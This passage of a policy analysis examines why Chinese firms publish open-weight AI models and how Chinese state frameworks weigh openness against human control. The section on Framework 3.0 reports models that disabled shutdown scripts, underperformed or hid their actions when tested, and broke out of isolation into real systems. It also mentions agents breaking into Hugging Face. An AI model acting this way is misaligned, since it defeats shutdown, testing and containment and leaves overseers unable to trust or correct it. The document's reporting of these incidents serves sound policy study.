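By August 2025, Yang Zhilin had also changed his position. He said Moonshot had published Kimi K2 partly out of belief and partly as a market strategy. He thought publishing didn't help Moonshot improve the base model but did help it find customers. For example, a start-up could train a specialised legal agent on top of K2. This is consistent with his earlier remark about laggards, since Moonshot was still behind the American leaders. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI made the same point about Chinese companies in general: "They cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share."

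Stanford HAI found that Chinese researchers also see open release as a way to gain credibility with their peers worldwide. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing earned the company respect. Such respect probably helps with recruitment, although the evidence is indirect. Investors may also like the publicity. MiniMax switched from closed to open releases in 2025 and later raised $619 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange, but investors could have bought the shares for many other reasons.

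A firm that gives away its weights can still sell access to the hosted model, because most customers lack the hardware to run a large model or don't want the trouble. DeepSeek evidently expects customers to keep paying, since it raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August 2026, the first such rise for an open model in Mozilla's data. But the MIT License lets other companies host the same weights without sharing revenue with DeepSeek, and this competition limits what DeepSeek can charge.

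Alibaba has a stronger business case because it also rents out computing power. Tsai expects open models to increase demand for AI, and therefore for Alibaba's cloud. He has contrasted companies like his with "pure-play model developers", who struggle to make money from open source. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% year on year in the September 2025 quarter, and Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of the growth to developers building on Qwen. Cloud revenue was growing quickly at many companies in 2025, so some of Alibaba's growth would have happened without Qwen.

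Free models also make it harder for competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic to charge high prices. Kotasthane and colleagues consider this one of five main explanations for open release. Free models certainly have this effect, but there is less evidence that Chinese firms planned it, though Yang said in 2024 that a laggard might publish a model "to stir things up".

Giving models away makes sense only if they don't cost too much to train. Lee estimated that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American ones. DeepSeek said R1 cost $294,000 to train, not counting the base model it started from. American companies and officials attribute part of the saving to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of this, and a White House official has accused Moonshot. If the accusations are true, American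 companies partly paid for the models their Chinese competitors give away. But costs are rising, and Kotasthane and colleagues put the price of training a frontier open model in 2026 at around $200 million.

### Computing power and Chinese chips

In May 2026, Liang told investors that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was therefore two years behind. Test scores suggest a lag of only a few months. Both figures may be right, since a firm can match a rival's scores on coding tests long before it can match its ability to train and serve new models. Tang Jie of Zhipu has also warned that the gap between Chinese and American models may not have narrowed at all.

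Observers disagree about whether this shortage explains open release. One argument is that Chinese firms can't serve enough users themselves, so they publish the weights and let others provide the computers. Kotasthane and colleagues reject it. They point to reports of idle capacity at Chinese cloud providers, and note that Alibaba, which has more computing power than any other Chinese developer, publishes the most models. If the shortage were the main cause, the firms with the fewest chips should have been the keenest to publish, but several start-ups at first tried to keep their models closed. This reasoning seems right for Alibaba, but it doesn't rule out that a shortage matters for a smaller firm like DeepSeek.

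According to Cheung and Wang, openness also makes up for scarce hardware because developers around the world improve the published models. Yang says publishing doesn't improve the base model, which counts against this claim, at least for the firm that publishes. The benefit is clearer for the industry as a whole, because labs can study and reuse each other's releases and avoid repeating expensive experiments. Lee compares this to a study group. But a firm would do even better by reading everyone else's work and keeping its own private, so the arrangement depends on reputation and customers giving firms a separate reason to publish.

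Open weights help Chinese chipmakers more directly. Most AI developers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, which makes it hard to switch to another brand. A chipmaker with a popular model's weights can adapt its own hardware and software to run that model well. Liang told the investors that Chinese products were rapidly eroding CUDA's advantage, although it still took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and production was limited. DeepSeek would gain from a domestic supplier that the US government can't cut off, and the Chinese state wants one too. American chipmakers also see the value of open weights. Nvidia and AMD published more new models on Hugging Face than anyone else in the first seven months of 2026, many of them optimised for their own chips.

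### The firms' case that openness is safer

Liang has defended openness mainly on grounds of innovation. He argued in 2024 that the advantages of keeping a model closed are temporary because others catch up. His company, DeepSeek, makes the safety argument in its December 2026 policy, where it argues that open weights increase transparency and strengthen society's defences, as 刘 reported. According to 赵, the company wants to manage the risks of publishing weights while keeping the benefits, and it rejects the idea that openness is itself the risk.

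DeepSeek's view of the risks has changed. In an older account of how its models work, it named immature technology and misuse as the two sources of risk. Its main example of immature technology was that models make things up. The company also wrote that "the technology itself is neutral", so risks come from how people use it. Loss of control does not fit easily into either category, but DeepSeek treats it as one of four main risks in its new policy.

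The first part of the safety case is that outsiders can inspect an open model and find its faults. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) lists this among the company's reasons for staying open. Researchers rely on open weights. At the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones. A developer could allow some of this work without publishing the weights by giving testers private access, but it would then choose who looks. An outsider who finds a fault in an open model can also repair it in their own copy.

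Open weights can also help defenders. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO* that American models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and that the company used a Chinese model to investigate. A defender with its own copy of a model can examine sensitive records without sending them to another company, and no provider can withdraw the model during an emergency. Attackers have the same access, however, so the case doesn't show which side gains more.

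The third argument is that open weights stop a few companies from controlling AI. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, by 龙, reports Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, as saying that technology companies won't want to hand their core abilities to a "black box" API they can't control. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of its top models in June 2026 supports his point.

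Open weights don't prevent every kind of concentration. Qwen was the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, so a fault in one Qwen model could end up in thousands of products whose makers never looked for it. The case for having many operators rather than a few also has little to do with the scientists' red lines, which are about systems that no operator controls.

### Why some firms keep models closed

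ByteDance has never fully accepted the case for openness. It publishes some models but keeps its most popular one, Doubao, and its best image and video generators closed. Because it already has a very large number of users in China, it has less need than a start-up to attract attention by giving models away.

Alibaba has gone back and forth on publishing its models' weights. It published most of the Qwen family in 2025 but sold its largest model, Qwen3-Max, only through an API. Chinese media reported a dispute inside the company in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to publish everything and management cared more about API revenue. Cheung and Wang think the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business. Alibaba later withheld Qwen-3.7. On 19 July, two days after Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness"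 in Shanghai, it announced that Qwen-3.8 would be open.

ASPI Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* attributes the reversal to the speech. The timing makes this plausible, but Kimi K3 had come out three days earlier, which also gave Alibaba a competitive reason to act. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba published in August, has 27 billion parameters, while Qwen3-Max has about a trillion, so that release alone doesn't show that Alibaba has resumed publishing its best models.

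Moonshot has a similar disagreement. Its technicians told a visiting analyst in May 2026 that the research team favoured open source because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. A month earlier, the newsletter ChinaTalk had noted that some Chinese labs were already keeping their latest weights private, and concluded that they couldn't keep training expensive models and releasing them for free.

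These reasons for keeping weights closed are all commercial. There is no sign that Alibaba held back Qwen3-Max or Qwen-3.7 because it thought the models were dangerous, or that ByteDance keeps Doubao closed to avoid a loss of control. A firm that closes a model to make money can publish the next one when the market or the political mood changes, even if that model is dangerous.

Some people in the industry do give security reasons for keeping some models closed. Tang Jie, who signed the Venice statement, wrote in the People's Daily in May 2025 that open and closed source were the industry's "two legs", which together would develop the ecosystem and safeguard national security. His argument concerns China's interests, not the possibility that a model might escape human control.

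DeepSeek used to promise to publish the weights of all its models. Under its new policy, it requires separate approval for publishing weights and for offering a hosted service, and will not release a model whose risks, including loss of control, it judges unacceptable. DeepSeek therefore has a stated safety reason to keep a model closed even when publishing it would be good for business.

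## How state documents combine openness with control

DeepSeek had little official guidance on which models are too dangerous to publish. Chinese leaders and regulators have encouraged open source since 2017, and since 2023 they have also said that AI must stay under human control. They often do both in the same document, without saying which aim takes priority if they conflict. Since 2024, their warnings about AI escaping control and about open-source models have both become much more specific, but they mostly treat these as separate problems.

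### Nine texts and their legal force

The table covers plans from the State Council (China's cabinet), rules from ministries, proposals to foreign governments and Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech. It also includes the three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 publishes under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration.

| Date | Text | On open source | On control | Binds companies? |
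|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | "Open source and openness" as a basic principle | AI should develop in a safe, reliable and controllable way | No, directs officials |
| July 2023 | Interim Measures on generative AI services | Nothing specific | Nothing on AI escaping control; equal emphasis on development and security | Yes |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Countries should share AI knowledge and open-source the technology | AI should always remain under human control | No |
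| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Open-source technology as a way to secure supply chains | Future AI might replicate itself and compete with humans for control | No |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Cross-border open-source communities, with safety guidelines | Risk testing and emergency response | No |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus" plan | Support for open-source projects and communities | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | No, directs officials |
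| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Faults spread to derived models; criminals can train malicious ones | AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence; circuit breakers | No |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | Encouragement of open source | AI should always remain under human control | No, guides officials |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Users can remove safety mechanisms; nobody can repair every copy | Models that resist shutdown or deceive testers; self-acceleration | No |

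The generative AI rules are the only document discussed here that binds companies. They barely cover open-weight models or loss of control in the scientists' sense, which they were not written to address. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer that uploads weights without running such a service appears to fall outside them. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, identify control over politically sensitive content as the main force behind China's binding AI regulations.

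The history of those rules shows how development and security can conflict in practice. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration proposed requiring developers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and outputs, a standard the Carnegie Endowment considers effectively impossible to meet. Chinese scholars published suggestions for softening the draft, and Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final version, released in July, adopted many of them. Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar, took the title of her analysis from a saying common in party circles: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

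The final rules commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Webster traces the idea to a formula Xi used in 2014, that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. On this view, falling behind in technology makes a country less secure, so a safety rule that slows its companies down also carries a security risk.

Companies are not legally required to follow the frameworks, but they would be unwise to ignore them. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law describes version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. TC260 also turns the frameworks into technical standards quickly. It published a draft plan for such standards four months after version 1.0, and it invited organisations to help write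 a standard for grading risks ten days after version 2.0. Some of these standards, which cover the labelling of AI-generated content, are already in force.

China does not yet have a broader AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into wider AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. By November, officials were preparing safety standards covering development through deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an aggregator's summary of press reports that gives no timetable.

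### Why the state encourages open source

The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. It was written at a time of heavy investment and minimal regulation, when officials thought of AI mainly as a set of applications such as facial recognition. Four years later, the government's 14th Five-Year Plan encouraged institutions to open-source their code. Officials argued that this sped up scientific and technological development, ASPI Strategist reported. The more practical AI Plus plan of 2025 encourages universities to give students credit for open-source contributions, as part of a much larger effort to spread AI through the economy, society and government.

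In documents meant for foreign governments, officials add that openness helps poorer countries. The 2023 initiative called for international assistance to close the gap in AI between rich and developing countries, and the AI Plus plan repeated the aim. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade earlier, except that it mainly offers access to models instead of loans. They also quote Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, who expects countries that adopt Chinese open models to accept the technical standards that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". Zhang's reasoning is not stated policy, but it helps explain why a government might see its companies' free models as a source of influence.

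Xi called for both openness and control in his speech in Shanghai. He urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). He also warned that AI was "advancing at a staggering speed" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The first of his four views on international AI development was about openness and shared benefit, and the second was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. He ended by asking for better measures against loss of control.

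Two months later, TC260 took the wording of Xi's second view as the guiding principle of Framework 3.0, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) confirms. It also repeated his demand that AI always remain under human control, but left his words on open source out of the framework's principles. The framework's principle on openness covers international cooperation on research, standards and rules. The omission doesn't mean that TC260 opposes open source, since a safety framework naturally emphasises safety. But quoting only Xi's first view to show that China has committed itself to open weights leaves out the half of the speech that regulators have so far used most.

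### From future scenarios to reported incidents

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 to implement the previous year's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to an introduction to the framework. The initiative had said only that AI should stay under human control, while the framework described how people might lose that control. TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI replicating itself, acquiring resources and power, developing self-awareness and competing with humans for control.

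In version 2.0, a year later, TC260 added the possibility that AI might suddenly become far more intelligent than expected, then start to acquire resources and copy itself. It also adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In an appendix, TC260 advised building in human control at critical stages so that people make the final decision. It also proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official explainer that the framework had made existential risks a policy consideration.

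Version 3.0 is different because much of it concerns things that models have already done. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a box on unexpected behaviour cites industry reports of three kinds of incident:

- After users ordered some models to shut down, the models changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task.
- Some models recognised that they were in a test, then performed worse on purpose or hid what they had done to get a better evaluation.
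- To raise their test scores, models broke out of isolation and into real systems outside.

TC260 doesn't name the models. The last item closely matches the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control or interrupt a model and to trust safety tests. These concerns are close to those behind the scientists' red line on deception.

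In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has begun to show a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed people's ability to foresee and control them. TC260 is describing a trend towards the kind of system that the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted to rule out, one that improves itself without human approval and help. Elsewhere it wants prompt action against any risk to human survival and research into common rules for catastrophic risks, but it does not specify a level of self-improvement at which a developer should stop.

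Regulators have been more concrete about agents. In joint guidelines issued in May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration asked developers to get better at detecting an agent's improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering afterwards. It also asked that users keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, which makes it sound like an engineering fault that a competent company can manage.

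It is unclear how much priority officials give the more extreme scenarios. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered such a loss unlikely in the near term. That assessment predates Framework 3.0 and the incidents of summer 2026, so it may be out of date.

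### What TC260 blames on open models

Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The two main risks TC260 identified are that a fault in an open base model can spread to every model built on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the most common base for new derivatives, was among the companies TC260 thanked for their help. TC260's only recommendation for these risks was to assess more carefully how security flaws spread from base models. Sheehan and Singer reasonably find this unsatisfying, because an assessment doesn't stop a criminal who already has the weights.

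In Framework 3.0, TC260 adds a direct comparison of open and closed models under the heading of unreliable safety mechanisms. A closed model's developer designs the safety mechanisms alone. Outsiders can't easily audit them, users can't adjust them, and the rules may be opaque. Users of an open model may remove, weaken or bypass its safety mechanisms, and nobody can repair a fault in every copy. TC260 does not say which kind of model is safer. The comparison also challenges the common American assumption that a closed model is safe by default, since the developer may be the only one who knows whether its safeguards work.

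Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under the Cyberspace Administration, has since said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs regular professional tests to find backdoors in open-source components and contaminated training data, and to measure the strength of guardrails. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that lets somebody take over a system or change its behaviour. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Under Chinese standards, outside evaluators and security researchers would also audit open models, according to The Straits Times.

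None of these passages addresses whether publishing a model's weights makes the model more likely to escape human control. Version 3.0 lists both the shortcomings of open models and the tendency of some models to resist shutdown as model risks, two items apart, but TC260's list does not include the case of a published model that resists shutdown.

The remedies also fit together poorly. A circuit breaker suits a hosted service better than downloaded weights, because users can remove it from weights they have downloaded. Framework 2.0 does propose a remedy that would still work after the weights are published: keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of a model's training. TC260 proposed this as protection against terrorists, whereas the scientists in London recommended similar filtering with open weights in mind. Such filtering does little about a model that misbehaves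 for reasons unrelated to weapons.

The separation may exist because different people worry about each subject. Supply-chain and cybersecurity specialists have long dealt with faulty open-source components and already have methods for finding them, while the idea that a system might seek power came mostly from AI researchers. TC260 brought many organisations together to write version 2.0, and a document with many authors can easily become a list of everyone's concerns. This explanation is a guess, and the separation could also come from a deliberate choice to avoid criticising Chinese companies' most successful export.

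### Three readings

Webster thinks the documents show that officials want both open models and security, and have not decided how to balance them. The government clearly has the power to stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so he infers that it did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He expects it to intervene only when risks that nobody can mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* similarly says that leaders have put AI safety on the agenda, but "they haven't made up their mind on what they think of it".

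The wording mostly supports Webster. Framework 3.0, which TC260 published a month after his article, did not settle the matter. One sentence in its general principles gives equal weight to development and security, calls innovation and development the "first priority", and makes preventing safety risks the starting point and the goal. An official could quote different parts of that sentence to defend a release or to block it.

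A more charitable interpretation is that officials leave the balance open on purpose. Wen argues that regulators should match safety measures to the specific risks they find as technology develops, rather than look for a fixed balance between safety and innovation. TC260 takes the same approach when it grades risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale. This is a sensible way to regulate a product that a company can change or withdraw, but it is less suited to open weights, which nobody can recall when a new risk appears. So even if the flexibility is deliberate, officials still have to decide how much they need to know about a model before its developer publishes it.

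Cheung and Wang see little contradiction. They argue that Beijing's idea of national security includes sovereignty and development, and that open weights serve both. A Chinese bank that uses a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, can't inspect the system and may lose access at any time. A Chinese closed model solves the first two problems, but the bank still depends on its supplier. If the bank has the weights, it can run the model offline and train it on confidential data. So can government departments and the military. The scholar Gu Lingyun called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty" at a roundtable convened in May 2026 by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court.

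Much in state documents fits this reading. Framework 1.0 recommended open-source technology in a passage on supply-chain security. In version 3.0, TC260 treats being cut off from chips, software, tools and services as a safety risk in itself, and accuses "individual countries" of using export controls to disrupt the global AI supply chain. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June 2026 gave Chinese officials an example of the kind of cutoff they feared.

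But a ministry or bank could get a model's weights under a private licence, without the developer releasing them publicly. Cheung and Wang's argument explains why the state wants Chinese institutions to hold weights, but it doesn't fully explain public release without other reasons, such as influence abroad, wider adoption and support for Chinese chips. Their evidence for the sovereignty argument also comes largely from scholars, and the wording of the frameworks doesn't rank sovereignty above the risks of open models.

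They do offer a reason why Beijing might see little danger in publication for now. A senior engineer at Zhipu told them that most people lack the computing power to run the best models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States has the computing power but already has stronger models. But hardware gets cheaper, and a group that can't run a model today may be able to run the same file in a few years. And if openness is valuable because it makes China more secure, that is no reason to permit an open model that officials come to see as a threat to China's security.

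In their article on Framework 2.0, Sheehan and Singer describe the party's fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". A system that nobody can steer would be beyond the party's control, but so would a system steered by the party's opponents, or AI-generated text produced faster than censors could keep up with. If officials have all of these in mind, their support for "human control" is weaker evidence that they share the scientists' concerns.

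Sheehan is right that "loss of control" covers more than rogue AI. The best evidence is in Framework 2.0, where TC260 warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Its concern is that extremists might obtain the knowledge from an AI system that is doing what its user wants. Version 3.0 likewise combines preventing misuse and requiring human control in a single principle. But TC260 also describes machines that copy themselves, refuse to shut down and deceive their testers, and concern about censorship or terrorism does not explain those passages. This narrower meaning has become more prominent with each version. Officials who want to restrict a release can appeal to either meaning, and the documents do not require them to specify which.

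The three readings are largely compatible. Cheung and Wang explain part of what officials gain from openness, Sheehan explains what they fear losing, and Webster is probably right that they have not worked out how to balance the two. His reading depends on there being a real tension between openness and control, and the Carnegie Endowment's history suggests that there is. Chinese policy has tended to favour growth when leaders felt technologically weak and control when they felt strong. By that pattern, the progress of Chinese models, which are now much closer to the frontier, should favour control, but the weak economy should favour growth.

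### The charge of fearmongering

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the dangers of advanced AI. He proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). He also described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun sharply rebuked him on 14 September. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) quoted the ministry dismissing the idea of a slowdown as "fearmongering" and Chinese state media calling it a "Cold War playbook".

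TC260 released Framework 3.0, with its warning about self-acceleration, on the same day as Guo's rebuke. The timing is probably a coincidence, because TC260 presented the framework at the opening of China's annual Cybersecurity Week, where it had released version 2.0 a year earlier. State media then publicised the framework and interviewed experts about it. Beijing gave another warning that week when the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote on 13 September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. The government would have had no reason to say this if it thought American companies were making up the power of their models.

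The ministry's use of "fearmongering" need not contradict TC260's worry, expressed in all three frameworks, about AI escaping human control. The ministry was responding to an American executive who had proposed a slowdown and cast China as the authoritarian side in a race, and an official can reject such a proposal while still believing that loss of control is a real risk. Lian Jye Su, of the research firm Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability". Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, similarly thinks Beijing regards the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

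The proposed remedies also differ. TC260 asks for testing, monitoring, human control of agents and better emergency plans, while treating innovation as the first priority. It does not recommend that companies develop AI more slowly. This is an awkward gap in Framework 3.0, because slowing down is an obvious option to consider if progress may be accelerating beyond people's ability to control it. The preface calls for vigilance instead. The ministry's statement is consistent with the policy TC260 recommends, but TC260's description of the risk gives some support to the people the ministry was criticising.

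Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of the framework was mainly for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers. Their argument also holds for version 3.0, since TC260 released both versions at a domestic event and has a record of turning the frameworks into Chinese standards. Thorbecke thinks Framework 3.0 was clearly aimed at Western audiences because it also appeared in English, but that is weak evidence because TC260 had published official English translations of the first two versions as well. The frameworks' warnings are therefore better evidence of what Chinese specialists believe than a spokesman's reply to a foreign businessman.

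There does seem to be a difference in urgency between China and the United States. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American developers were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel those risks, though he acknowledged the need for balance. Several Chinese experts told Webster that Americans would probably meet any extraordinary danger first. That could give officials time to block a Chinese release if the Americans disclosed what went wrong, but the gap may be too short, since open models are only a few months behind on some tasks.

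Xi visited Washington later in September and said that "AI must be kept under human control". The White House announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government agreed to slow anything down. Before the talks, Trump had said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

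## Chinese proposals and rules to limit the strongest releases

Beijing rejected a slowdown but could still decide which finished models may leave China. Some Chinese legal scholars want the state to keep certain models unpublished, and officials raised this possibility with leading developers in the summer of 2026. That October, two ministries proposed a much milder rule. Firms would need a licence to publish the weights of the strongest models, but they would normally get it automatically.

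### What the legal scholars want

Gu Lingyun, who described open weights as infrastructure with implications for sovereignty, also worries about them. According to Cheung and Wang, Gu told the Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026 that once people modify published weights and pass them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they went.

At the same meeting, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed dividing open-source technology into three tiers.

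| Tier | What the state would require |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose technology | A filing with the regulator |
| Strategic and frontier technology | A security assessment and substantive export controls |
| Core technology that bears on national security | No open release in principle, or a limited one within a strictly controlled scope |

Chen seems concerned about national security, including the loss of valuable technology to other countries. His tiers rank technology by its importance to the state, not by how much harm it could do, so an official could put a harmless but commercially valuable model in the top tier.

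In a 2026 article, Huang Li called for a "negative list" of models whose weights nobody may publish. A model would go on the list if someone could misuse its weights to work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

The part of Huang's list about weapons is close to what the scientists in London recommended. The part about vulnerabilities is very broad, because a model that writes good software can usually find flaws in it too. It would probably cover Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In one of Anthropic's tests, that model carried out a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Unless Huang sets a threshold for hacking ability, her list could stop most releases of strong coding models.

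Cheung and Wang name three other supporters of tiered regulation:

- Zhang Huibin, the Chongqing law professor who wants Chinese technology to "carry rules" abroad, wrote about open weights with Xu Lei in June 2026. They were concerned about China's dependence on foreign closed models. They also pointed out that US law has no tool for stopping Chinese weights from spreading. Zhang's plan for influence needs most models to stay open, so he has a reason to keep the restricted tier small.
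- Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led the group that drafted a Model Law on Artificial Intelligence. It is an academic proposal that no Chinese legislature commissioned. He published an article on the legal governance of open-source models in 2024.
- Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote with He Jiaxin in 2025 about legal safeguards for "responsible innovation" in open-source AI. Given her warning that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, she probably values tiers partly because they spare weaker models from heavy rules.

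Zhou and Zhang Linghan wrote before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so Chinese interest in tiers predates the alarm over that model's hacking skills. The dangers the scholars name are mostly misuse, dependence and the loss of sensitive technology. According to Cheung and Wang, neither Chen nor Huang cites self-replication, deception or resistance to shutdown as a reason to keep a model closed. Huang's list might still cover some models that the scientists fear, since a model would probably need hacking skills to copy itself onto other people's servers.

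### The July meetings and the summer's releases

On 7 July 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS. Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Such an offence would protect only technology that firms keep secret, which suggests officials were at least partly worried about losing an advantage.

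Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, quoted in the South China Morning Post the day after the Reuters report, gave a different reason for a possible clampdown (Shen, 2026). He thought that as open models approached the cyber and biological risks of Mythos, China might "make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release, especially with open weights.

Chinese companies kept releasing open-weight models that summer. Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, nine days after the Reuters report and soon published its weights. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed it. Alibaba and Z.ai, which had both been at the meetings, published more models in August. Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities had advanced faster than expected late in training, but it released the weights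 two weeks after launching the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.3 the best at cyber tasks among the open-weight models it had evaluated, and about four months behind the American frontier.

By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to a national audience. Ten days earlier in Shanghai, Xi had endorsed both openness and control. Tiers let the government pursue both if it can agree on the boundaries between tiers.

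In September, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes that lets judges clear an open-source developer of liability when someone else uses its code to infringe a person's rights, provided the developer gave the code away for free and publicly explained its functions and security risks. In *最高院出台新规：开源AI软件如何做风险披露才能真正免责？*, the lawyer You Yunting, 游 (2026), checked the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. He found standard disclaimers and no description of risks, so he doubts that they qualify. The opinion refers to "code modules", which may or may not include weights. At most, the opinion gives developers a reason to disclose risks, but it doesn't stop them from publishing a dangerous model.

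### What the October proposal would control

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Notice No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26.

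The details are in an annex, which two Chinese articles summarise: Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) and 荣's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), in the magazine South Wind Window. The table combines their accounts with the ministry's own examples.

| Area | Export prohibited | Export restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data", and the core technology of models above any one of three thresholds |
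| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set performance levels |
| Cyber tools | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Chips and clusters | None, in 荣's account | Advanced chip design; key technology for clusters of 10,000 or more accelerators |

Chinese data law has categories for "important" data and the more sensitive "core" data. The limits on models trained on either kind apply regardless of the model's size.

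For other large models, reaching one of these thresholds is enough:

- at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations) in training;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- capability among the top ten in the world.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text, counting only the parameters the model uses for that token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would therefore need about 170 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Most of the largest Chinese models use only some of their parameters for each token, so many of them will probably reach 2 trillion parameters in total before they reach the compute threshold.

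荣 lists Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 as over the parameter limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is under the limit, but 荣 ranks it among the world's top ten models. That ranking would be enough to restrict it if DeepSeek had not already published the weights.

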